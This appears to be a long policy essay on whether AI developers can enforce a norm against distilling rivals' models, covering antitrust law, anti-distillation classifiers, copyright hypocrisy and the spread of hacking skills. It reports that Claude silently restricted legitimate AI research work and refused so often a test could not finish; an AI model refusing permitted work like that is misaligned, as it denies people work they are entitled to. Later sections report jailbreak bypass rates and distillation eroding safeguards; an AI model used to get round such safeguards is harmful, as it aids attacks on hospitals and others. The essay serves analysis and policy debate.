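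American dress designers learned this in 1941. Copyright did not protect their designs, so garment makers had formed the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members refused to sell to shops that also sold copies. The guild registered designs, sent shoppers to look for copies, ran a tribunal for disputes and fined members who broke its rules. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, many because they feared losing their supplies.

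The guild met most of the conditions for an effective norm, including a way to punish members who would not punish others. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal. The guild said it was protecting designers from piracy, but the Court answered that this would not justify the boycott even if copying were unlawful.

Courts have since become less strict about some joint refusals. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said that judges should not automatically condemn a group for excluding a competitor unless, for example, the group has market power or controls something the competitor needs. This offers frontier developers little reassurance, because a boycott would deter a startup only if the startup needed their models, and a court would be most suspicious in that case.

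A company acting alone is generally free to choose its customers. OpenAI could read that a startup had distilled Claude and decide by itself to close the startup's account. Comedians' boycotts often work this way, with each participant deciding alone. But if three competitors exchange information about a startup and all drop it the same week, the startup's lawyers will argue that the three had agreed to do so.

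The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange technical signs of a cyber threat for security purposes. Sokhansanj noted in July 2026 that Congress had extended this exemption only through 30 September, while it considered a longer renewal. The safe harbour that Sokhansanj wants for sharing information about distillation could come from official guidance that builds on this exemption or from a new law.

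Even when it is in force, the exemption does only a limited amount to support a norm against distillation. It applies more clearly to false accounts, which version 3 forbids, than to a customer that uses its own name but breaks the terms of service. It also expressly does not permit boycotts. Without the exemption, developers would have less legal certainty, but sharing information would not automatically become illegal. In 2014, before the exemption existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

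A broader exemption could legalise joint boycotts, but it would also let the companies with the best models decide together which smaller competitors may use them. Sokhansanj's narrower safe harbour, which would protect only cooperation against illegitimate access, seems the better compromise, although each developer would still have to impose any punishment alone.

Antitrust law matters less for Chinese distillers. Anthropic already refuses to serve them and needs no agreement with OpenAI to do so.

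### Closing the door

A single developer can withdraw access to its own models, as a chef can stop sharing recipes. Access is the one thing the accused companies clearly want from American developers, as MiniMax's reported rush to use a newly released Claude model suggests.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies, however, is a poor punishment for distilling. Anthropic cites national security and extends the ban to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Even ByteDance, which reportedly refuses to distil its rivals' models, cannot buy access. Because the ban applies to Chinese developers whether or not they distil, it gives them no reason to refrain.

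Account closures are better targeted because they depend on what the customer does. The Chinese financial reporter 许 writes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that by October 2026 Anthropic had closed tens of thousands of accounts it linked to distillation, some within two hours of the first attempt. But new accounts replace the closed ones.

A distiller also keeps the answers it has already collected. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because one expensive question can be used many times (AsiaOne). A developer that loses access can't distill the next Claude model, but it can keep training student models on answers from the last one.

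Anthropic has therefore tried to make access less useful to distillers. It already hid Claude's full reasoning, and in October it described three more kinds of protection. A feature called preserved thinking stops affected API customers from editing the record of Claude's earlier work in a conversation. Classifiers, which are programs that sort requests, block attempts to extract the hidden reasoning. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and it charges for requests that its most accurate classifiers block.

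According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The quotation in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) refers specifically to reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting plenty of ordinary answers. The estimate also comes from Anthropic, which can count only the extraction it detects.

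In one of Anthropic's experiments, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while a student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The loss is substantial, but a developer might still want a model that scores 71.8%. To judge how much of the benefit of distillation is lost by using summaries, we would also need the student's score before any training on Claude's outputs.

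In the earlier model of deterrence, these safeguards reduce the gain from copying, *g*, but do little to increase the copier's loss. This is an advantage when a distiller does not care what Anthropic thinks of it. It also means the safeguards can work without any norm.

### What honest users pay

Hiding Claude's reasoning makes it harder for programmers and scientists to check how it reached an answer. Preserved thinking requires some developers to rewrite software that used to work. Anthropic first applied it to new API accounts, where it saw the most abuse, but according to its help page, preserved thinking applies to every API account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The company has also tightened its checks on students, security researchers and startups, because people who set up false accounts often posed as them.

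Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a company that sent a million honest requests would have about 1,000 of them blocked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that an honest customer may have to pay for a request that Claude never answered. The errors will probably affect researchers who study how models reason, whose requests may look very much like a distiller's, more often than people who ask Claude to write poems.

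A related dispute in June 2026 showed how easily such safeguards can damage trust. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's help with frontier AI development without telling users when a limit applied. These limits were separate from its distillation safeguards, which did notify users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argued that nobody can clearly separate frontier development from other AI research, including safety research, and that Anthropic's classifier would probably flag honest work. Anthropic apologised within weeks, calling invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and promising to show users when it restricted a request (quoted in Willison, 2026).

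Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. That is a bigger sacrifice than a chef makes by keeping a recipe to himself. But Anthropic, like the chef, is protecting itself, so its refusal doesn't show that any developer would turn away a paying customer for distilling somebody else's model.

Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. It acknowledges that the incentives often favour doing nothing, since defences are expensive and distillers pay for the outputs they collect. A competitor that ignored the appeal would save money and might gain the customers Anthropic had turned away, but it would also help those customers build a rival to its own model.

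## Does the charge of hypocrisy weaken the norm?

Anthropic's appeals for help against distillers have struck many people as hypocritical. After the company accused three Chinese developers in February 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the reaction as notably sceptical and quoted a Reddit comment, "How the turn tables". *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, compared Anthropic's complaint with those of authors, artists and performers whose work had been used to train AI models.

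Critics seldom spell out the whole argument, but it has four steps:

1. AI developers trained their models on other people's work without consent, and they call this fair.
2. Distillation is similar in every way that matters.
3. So developers cannot consistently condemn distillation.
4. People do not obey a rule whose sponsors do not keep it, so the anti-distillation norm will fail.

The last step doesn't follow from the one before it. A developer that trains on novels without permission, but never on a rival's outputs, follows the anti-distillation norm. It breaks only a broader rule against training on anyone's work without consent, which it never endorsed. To call the developer a hypocrite, a critic has to show that its complaint about distillation depends on the broader rule. The charge is easier to make against xAI, because Musk testified that it had partly distilled OpenAI's models.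 But OpenAI and Anthropic complain much more about distillation than xAI does.

### Training without consent

American copyright law allows some copying without the owner's permission, under the doctrine of fair use. Judges weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A use that gives the work a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify. OpenAI relies on this doctrine in its dispute with the New York Times and defends it publicly in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

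On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in the New York Times copyright case, apparently the government's first intervention in the copyright suits over AI training (Insurance Journal, 2026, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*). The department argued that OpenAI copies articles to learn statistical patterns in language, which is a different purpose from informing or entertaining readers. It also warned that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The law professor Matthew Sag broadly agrees with the department but notes that the judge can ignore its brief (Sag, 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*).

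Anthropic has already paid for some of its training data, though not voluntarily. In summer 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a second judge gave final approval in July 2026, after authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. Because Alsup objected only to how Anthropic got the books, the company can pay their authors and still argue that training on a book needs no permission.

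*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), a survey of the cases, reports that American courts had still not decided by 5 November 2026 whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another group of authors lost on fair use. But in September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's material.

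The first step of the argument does not depend on the outcome. Developers license some of their data, but they took a great deal more without asking and maintain that this was fair.

### Ross and Westlaw

The September appeal is the closest American courts have come to judging something like distillation. Editors at Westlaw, a legal research service, write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A start-up called Ross Intelligence wanted to train its own legal search engine on these headnotes. Westlaw refused to license them because Ross was a competitor, according to the ABA Journal. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from another company, whose writers had used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to frame the questions in the memos.

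Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The appeals court held that Ross's use was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that Ross had used the material for a "highly similar purpose" to compete directly with its source. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported that the court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

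Moonshot's alleged conduct resembles Ross's. Anthropic will not sell to Moonshot, which allegedly gets Claude's answers through intermediaries and uses them to build a competing product. The ruling therefore gives developers a principled reply to the second step of the argument. Unlike a chatbot trained on a novel, a chatbot trained on Claude's answers does the same thing as its source. Someone who accepts the court's reasoning can consistently call training on novels fair and training on Claude's answers unfair.

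The same reasoning threatens developers whose products substitute for the material they were trained on. The New York Times argues that OpenAI has created substitutes for its journalism, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The ruling does not bind the New York court, and Ross's search engine only retrieved passages from judgments, so a judge could distinguish it from ChatGPT. Unlike Anthropic, Westlaw also held copyright in the text that its competitor used.

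### What authors could also say

Developers usually point to four differences between distillation and their own training: the distillers' false identities, the contract they accepted, their direct competition with the teacher model, and the loss of safeguards. Authors whose work was used in that training can make parts of the first three complaints against developers.

Most authors cannot complain of being deceived, since collecting public web pages usually involves no deception. But Anthropic's use of pirate sites was arguably worse than using false accounts, because distillers at least paid for Claude's answers. In October 2026 Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, accusing it of circumventing technological protection (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). If they prove it, Anthropic did to newspapers roughly what version 3 of the norm forbids developers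 to do to one another.

The contract is a clearer difference, since an API customer accepts the terms of service, while a novelist has no agreement with the companies that train on her books. But nobody gave her the chance to propose one. If distillation were wrong only because it breaks a promise, a company could avoid doing wrong by taking what it wanted without asking, and it would be strange to reward that. Website owners have a stronger case than novelists because many of them publish terms that forbid scraping, though courts are less willing to enforce terms that a visitor never clicked to accept. Jenkins notes that Anthropic's own consumer terms forbid users to crawl or scrape its services.

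The courts disagree about direct competition. The judge in *Kadrey* ruled for Meta but suggested in passing that AI-written text could harm authors by flooding the market, even if none of it closely resembled their books. Alsup rejected that theory in Anthropic's case. The law professor Christopher Yoo, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026), thinks authors must show more than that training led to lost sales. The Justice Department called the *Kadrey* judge's analysis "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). Sag agrees with the department that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such.

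In their disputes with authors, AI companies need to argue that a novelist has no right to be free of competition from a product that learned from her books. This makes it awkward for them to complain about distillers, because it is then hard to see why Anthropic should be free of competition from a product that learned from Claude. Anthropic could reply that copyright law does not cover everything that is unfair, but the novelist could say that too.

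Authors can make the same complaints about copying as Anthropic, except for the loss of safeguards, because a novel has none to remove. But this difference matters only for the small part of distillation that involves dangerous capabilities, and it gives Anthropic no reason to object to a distiller that adds good safeguards of its own.

Authors have a stronger claim to ownership than AI developers, because they own the copyright in their books while nobody owns most of what Claude writes. Jenkins finds it ironic that Google calls distillation "IP theft" when the distiller sees only a model's outputs. To prove such theft in court, an AI company would have to argue that something it owns survives in its model's answers and then in the student model's weights. Authors could use the same reasoning to argue that their writing survives in the weights of GPT and Claude. This may be one reason developers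 rely on their contracts instead.

The second step of the argument is therefore too strong. A direct competitor that uses false accounts behaves worse than a company that trains on public web pages. But many authors object mainly that someone built a profitable product from their work without asking, and a developer whose model has been distilled makes much the same objection.

### Washington's two positions

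*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026), an essay in Lawfare, accuses the US government of hypocrisy. The Justice Department told the New York court that a licensing requirement would help "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered". The following week, the security agencies published their advisory against Chinese distillers. Klaassen objects that the government calls it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing, but a "malicious attack" when Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs.

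The government could partly answer the charge by saying that it was addressing two different wrongs. The Justice Department was writing about copying text, and the agencies were writing largely about fraud. Someone can support free access to a library and still object to a visitor who gets in with a stolen card. But the agencies' objections went beyond fraud to include Moonshot's use of GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone train on.

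The government could also say that it is supposed to favour American companies. That would make its position coherent, since cheap training data and protection from distillation both help them. But it would give Chinese developers no reason to accept the rule as a norm, and people outside the United States little reason to punish them for breaking it. China's commerce ministry has already used the charge of hypocrisy in its defence, pointing out that American companies distil Chinese models.

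### Does hypocrisy make people disobey?

A rule can be right even if the people who recommend it break it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people may lose the standing to condemn an act if they have done it themselves, though their criticism may still be true. Listeners can judge whether a criticism is true separately from whether the critic has standing to make it. For example, Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) defends the Justice Department's legal position while saying, in its full headline, that the department has no credibility.

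In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand found that participants judged hypocrites, who condemned misconduct they engaged in themselves, more harshly than people who lied directly about behaving well. But participants did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted to the misconduct. The researchers concluded that people dislike hypocrites mainly because condemning something implies that you don't do it.

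On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic might harm themselves less by acknowledging the similarity than by denying it. They openly say that they train on copyrighted text, but they do not concede that authors have a complaint like their own complaint about distillation.

Hypocrisy can also make people less willing to take advice. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber reported two large online surveys in which participants read about a climate researcher who recommended saving energy, for example by flying less. Participants found the advice much less credible and were less inclined to follow it when the researcher was described as having a large carbon footprint. This evidence bears more directly on compliance, but participants reported only what they intended to do.

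Experiments with real money suggest that people also care about what everyone else is doing. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr had 44 participants decide how much they would put into a pot that benefited their whole group, for every possible average contribution by the others. Half would give more if the others gave more, while about 30% would give nothing no matter what the others gave.

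Gächter and Elke Renner later used a repeated game of this kind to study leaders, who contributed first while the others watched. The leader's example strongly affected what followers gave at the beginning. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to what other followers had given than to the leader's current contribution. If AI developers behave similarly, OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct matters most while a norm is forming, and the number of other companies that distil matters more after that.

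None of these studies involved companies deciding how to train a product worth billions of dollars. A laboratory with fewer chips than its rivals would have reason to distil Claude even if Anthropic had paid every author in full. MiniMax's reported switch to Anthropic's newest model within a day of its release looks more like an attempt to distil the best model available than a protest about copyright.

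The charge probably does more damage to enforcement. Customers, researchers and other developers gain nothing directly by punishing a distiller, so they welcome a reason to stay out of it. Garry Tan used the charge as such a reason when he argued that customers should be free to train on the answers they buy. Nobody has measured how many people the charge has deterred from punishing distillers.

The charge of hypocrisy could make copying harder to deter. In the invented example from the earlier model of deterrence, a copier gains 100 from copying and loses 180 in a full boycott, so the group has to discover about 56% of copiers to deter them. If a third of the group decides that the victim deserves no help, and the copier's loss falls by a third to 120, the group has to discover about 83%.

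### People who keep the rule they enforce

Chefs and comedians are less open to the charge of hypocrisy because they follow the rules they enforce. A chef who wants credit for his recipes also has to credit other people's. A comedian who reports a thief cannot safely steal jokes herself, and she complains to people who have also written material that someone could steal.

The developers who want an anti-distillation norm give up much less by following it than companies that are behind do, because a company with one of the best models has little need to learn from a weaker one. Frontier developers would give up more if they fell behind and needed a rival's outputs. Chefs switch roles more easily, since a chef who is asked for a recipe one month may need help with a technique the next.

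Still, a norm can survive a good deal of unfairness to outsiders. Nineteenth-century American publishers kept to their trade courtesy for decades, even though it gave foreign authors no right to be paid and those authors had good reason to call them pirates. The publishers respected one another's claims because they were in the same business and could retaliate. That history counts against the fourth step of the argument.

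AI developers might manage a norm like the publishers', but they would be protecting themselves from one another while authors were suing most of them. The publishers' norm also gave each member something to protect, whereas a small developer with no frontier model gains little from a rule against distilling.

### Which version escapes the charge?

Version 1, which forbids all training on a rival's outputs, is the most vulnerable to the charge of hypocrisy because it would give a chatbot's answers more protection than the chatbot's maker thinks a novelist's book deserves.

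Version 2, which forbids training that violates a rival's terms of service, is only a little better. A distiller who accepted the terms has broken a promise, while a company that scraped a website may not have. But a developer that ignores website owners' written objections is in a weak position to insist that rivals respect its terms.

Version 3 can escape the charge of hypocrisy if developers follow it in their dealings with everyone. A company that identifies its web crawlers honestly, respects logins and paywalls, and buys its books can condemn false accounts without hypocrisy. Anthropic is a poor spokesman for this rule because of its history with pirate sites, and the Canadian publishers' suit could make it a worse one. A developer with a cleaner record could argue for the rule more convincingly.

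Version 4, the rule against copying dangerous capabilities without their safeguards, has nothing to do with how developers treated authors. Its sponsors could still be hypocrites about safety, for example if they condemned a student model for answering questions that their own models also answer.

### Paying, opting out and waiting

Developers could try to answer the charge by paying for training data, but Sag argues that they cannot license everything they use. He says that collective licensing works for millions of songs but will not scale to the billions of rights involved in training a frontier model, and that existing deals cover only a tiny fraction of the data. The price might be affordable. A billion web pages at a dollar each would cost $1 billion, less than Anthropic's settlement with authors, but someone would still have to find the owners and get their agreement.

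Developers do pay some owners of large, valuable collections, such as Reddit. Paying only those who can bargain would leave most writers with the same complaint, but it would at least support a proposal like Sequoia Capital's for licensed distillation. This is because a developer that pays to learn from others can more reasonably charge others to learn from its models.

Honouring opt-outs would answer the charge more directly, because a ban on distillation in the terms of service is itself an opt-out. A developer that doesn't train on material whose owner has objected can ask rivals to treat its outputs the same way. European law already has a similar rule, under which companies may copy text they can lawfully access in order to analyse it, unless the owner has reserved that right. But opt-outs come too late for models already trained, and they help only people who know about them. Developers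 would also be tempted to ignore opt-outs, since a rival that did so would have more data.

A third possibility is for developers to permit distillation after a delay, for example by banning training on a new model's answers only for the first year. That is much less protection than copyright gives authors. It would answer the complaint of open-model builders that frontier companies learned from everyone's published work and now let nobody learn from theirs. But a distiller trying to match the newest model would have little reason to wait. The policy would also do nothing for novelists, because the people who gained from it would be other AI developers.

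## How far does distillation spread dangerous capabilities?

Frontier developers say that distillation threatens public safety as well as their income. Their argument combines three claims: distillation brings a student model close to frontier performance, it passes on dangerous skills such as hacking, and it does not pass on the teacher's safeguards. Each claim could be true without the others. A student might become an excellent programmer but a poor hacker, or a good hacker that still refuses to help criminals.

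### Does distillation close the gap to the frontier?

Small models can learn a lot from a commercial model's responses. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters at first solved fewer than 1% of a set of school maths problems. Training it on worked solutions from cheaper GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised its score to between 52 and 55%, but training it on final answers alone raised it to only 3%. On harder problems, its score rose from 1% to between 12 and 16% with worked solutions, and to 11% with final answers alone.

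*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method for longer tasks, in which the student consults a stronger model during training without access to that model's weights. A 9-billion-parameter student gained 9.9 percentage points on a test of command-line work and 4.4 on a test of software engineering. On one of these tests, it nearly matched a 35-billion-parameter model of the same generation. The gains are useful but leave the student far from the frontier.

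Style seems to transfer more easily than accuracy. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), distillation taught a very small model to summarise texts. The training closed 92% of the gap between the model and its teacher in summary length, but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source.

Kimi K3 is about 300 times the size of the largest of these students, so the experiments do not show how much Moonshot gains from Claude. Lambert estimated the benefit of Claude data on Interconnects in February 2026, after Anthropic's first accusations. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Ai2 had used 20 billion tokens of comparable examples in one stage of training Olmo 3. Lambert concluded that the Claude data could meaningfully improve a model but was probably not crucial to either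 company. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

Anthropic's September figures have made that estimate out of date. On Lambert's assumption, the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's two-week total would contain 120 to 300 billion. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this was used in training, but the amount DeepSeek collected is no longer "negligible". Sokhansanj had cited DeepSeek as a powerful developer that had barely distilled Claude. That example still holds for DeepSeek's V4 model, which came out before the July campaign.

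The benefit also depends on when in training a developer uses the data. A model that never succeeds at a task gains little from reinforcement learning, but worked examples from a stronger model can help it start succeeding. After that, most of the computing power goes to reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. In *How distillation is used today*, written after K3's release, Lambert argues that distillation contributes less than it used to because developers now do much more reinforcement learning.

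*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese progress would not slow much without access to American models. Chinese laboratories could pay local experts to write training examples, as American laboratories already do. They could also manage without examples, since DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Zyphra distils other models itself, so the researcher knows the method but has an interest in defending it. The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, also expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback, and thinks it would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies.

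American officials make the much stronger claim that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had found American models' watermarks in many Chinese ones. A watermark shows only that a model learned from another model's text. Officials have published no measure of how much ability Chinese models gained this way, though they may have secret evidence that supports their claim.

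Benchmark scores cannot measure this either. SCSP, a think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, acknowledges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that "convergence does not establish causation". It reads Epoch AI's capability index as showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by that November. The security agencies' September advisory dates the campaigns it describes from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before or near their start. Chinese developers may have distilled GPT earlier, but they also made advances of their own. For example, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress in April that DeepSeek had invented a way to reduce the computation needed for long texts, and that other Chinese laboratories,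 including Zhipu, had adopted it (Chan, 2026).

The public evidence suggests that distillation saves time and chips, especially for particular skills, but does not support the claim that it is the main reason Chinese models have caught up.

### Do dangerous skills come with the rest?

Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into a field where American models are far ahead. Hacking is such a field, and governments have tested models on it more thoroughly than on most others. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that recent open-weight models took four to seven months to match closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

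Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general reputation suggested. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

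The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but someone distilling those models would normally face the safeguards. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so few such answers would have reached K3's training data. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on training K3 to hack. If the explanation is right, safeguards on a model also limit what other models can learn by distilling it.

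That protection would be incomplete. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that open-weight models got better at dangerous chemistry after being trained on a frontier model's seemingly harmless answers.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the most worrying open-weight model so far. The company announced it in August 2026 and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview in April for the same reason. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), compares the two models. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, results that Vonk (2026) reproduces in *Open weights, no brakes*.

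Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has accused it of distillation, so independent tests of Zhipu's models are valuable. The security firm Irregular found that one of them, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading closed models.

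It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 learned these skills from American models. Zhipu attributes them to further reinforcement learning on GLM-5.2's base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu set out to distil American models' hacking abilities. Both accounts could be true, since a developer can use a few stolen examples to get reinforcement learning started. But if the skills came mostly from Zhipu's own training, even perfect compliance with an anti-distillation norm might only have delayed GLM-5.3.

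Distillation may now add little to the spread of dangerous knowledge, as opposed to skill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that all the frontier models it tested, including open-weight ones, beat human experts on a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, so this does not show what a criminal could do. It does mean a fair test of a distilled model has to compare it with the open-weight models a criminal could already download.

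### What did Chinese military researchers distil?

Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, some by researchers with military ties. A separate Reuters review also found military researchers training on American models' outputs. Three of Cheung's examples have a clear American teacher:

| Researchers | Teacher | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police counterterrorism laboratory | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Step-by-step reasoning |
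| A military unit that may belong to the Rocket Force | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Summarising computer code |
| North University of China, which has roots in the arms industry | Claude | Classifying text, with social media monitoring as a proposed use |

These uses are modest. InstructGPT dates from 2022, and a program that summarises code is far from being a weapon. An army could now do all three tasks with an open-weight model, without an account at an American AI company. The social media classifier could help with censorship, but it does not need a frontier model.

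Cheung replies that the papers show only a lower bound on what China can do, because they appear a year or two after the experiments and the most sensitive work stays secret. That is reasonable, but secret work cannot count as evidence of greater capabilities until someone finds it.

Some of the papers are also less relevant than they appear. Cheung cites one from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation. Its title describes an attack on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. The attack used distillation to make a tampered model harder to detect, not to copy Claude or GPT. Most of the surveillance projects Cheung found, such as one that fits face recognition into street cameras, distilled Chinese models.

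Cheung calls the role of distillation in Chinese AI problematic but "not decisive". Distillation's largest military effect may be indirect. SCSP finds documented cases of the Chinese state using DeepSeek and Qwen, so the government also has access to whatever those models gained from Claude.

### Do the safeguards survive?

Models from developers accused of distillation have often done badly in safety tests. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* describes weak safeguards as a consistent finding of CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

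The newer results are more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests that openly described a crime, and it resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it never refused to build an attack when the request mentioned no malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

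Refusals may also be easy to bypass. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but unskilled attackers could bypass its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, using simple methods that failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

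Distillation could be part of the cause. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that student models became more likely to comply with harmful requests even when they had learned only from harmless tasks. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students became less safe even though researchers had trained them on a teacher's safe refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces part of such failures to the student's base model, whose earlier behavior can return after the student has learned the teacher's safety reasoning.

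However, distillation does not weaken every safeguard. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning model leaked less private information than ordinary chat models did. They also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary models almost never refused them.

These experiments show what distillation does to a student that gets no proper safety training afterwards. A commercial developer can add that training, and whether it does probably matters more than the distillation itself. Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3 it added filters for risky requests, monitoring and training to refuse malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. OpenAI went further before releasing its own open-weight models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company tried to make the larger model dangerous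 through further training, as a malicious user might, and concluded that the model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

Developers can also have weak safeguards without distilling a rival's models. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in models from xAI and Google (The Next Web). xAI has partly distilled OpenAI's models, but Google is one of the companies complaining about distillation.

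A better test would be to train the same base model with and without a rival's outputs, give both versions the same safety training, and compare them. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study whether distillation transfers or removes safeguards and whether it materially improves dangerous abilities. CAISI's published assessments compare finished models from different companies, so they cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of the developers' other choices.

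Even if an open-weight model perfectly inherited its teacher's refusals, they would offer limited protection, because anyone who has the weights can train them away.

### Why one release can be enough

If a rival copies a chef's recipe, the chef can invent another dish and the rival can take the copy off the menu. Comedy survives some theft because each stolen joke does limited damage. In Bendor and Swistak's model, a norm can hold even if up to a third of the group ignores it.

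A dangerous open-weight model is different because nobody can withdraw it once it is published. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards or shut the model down. UK AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, since people can copy them and run them on private machines. The harm also falls on people outside the AI industry, such as patients when criminals use the model to attack a hospital.

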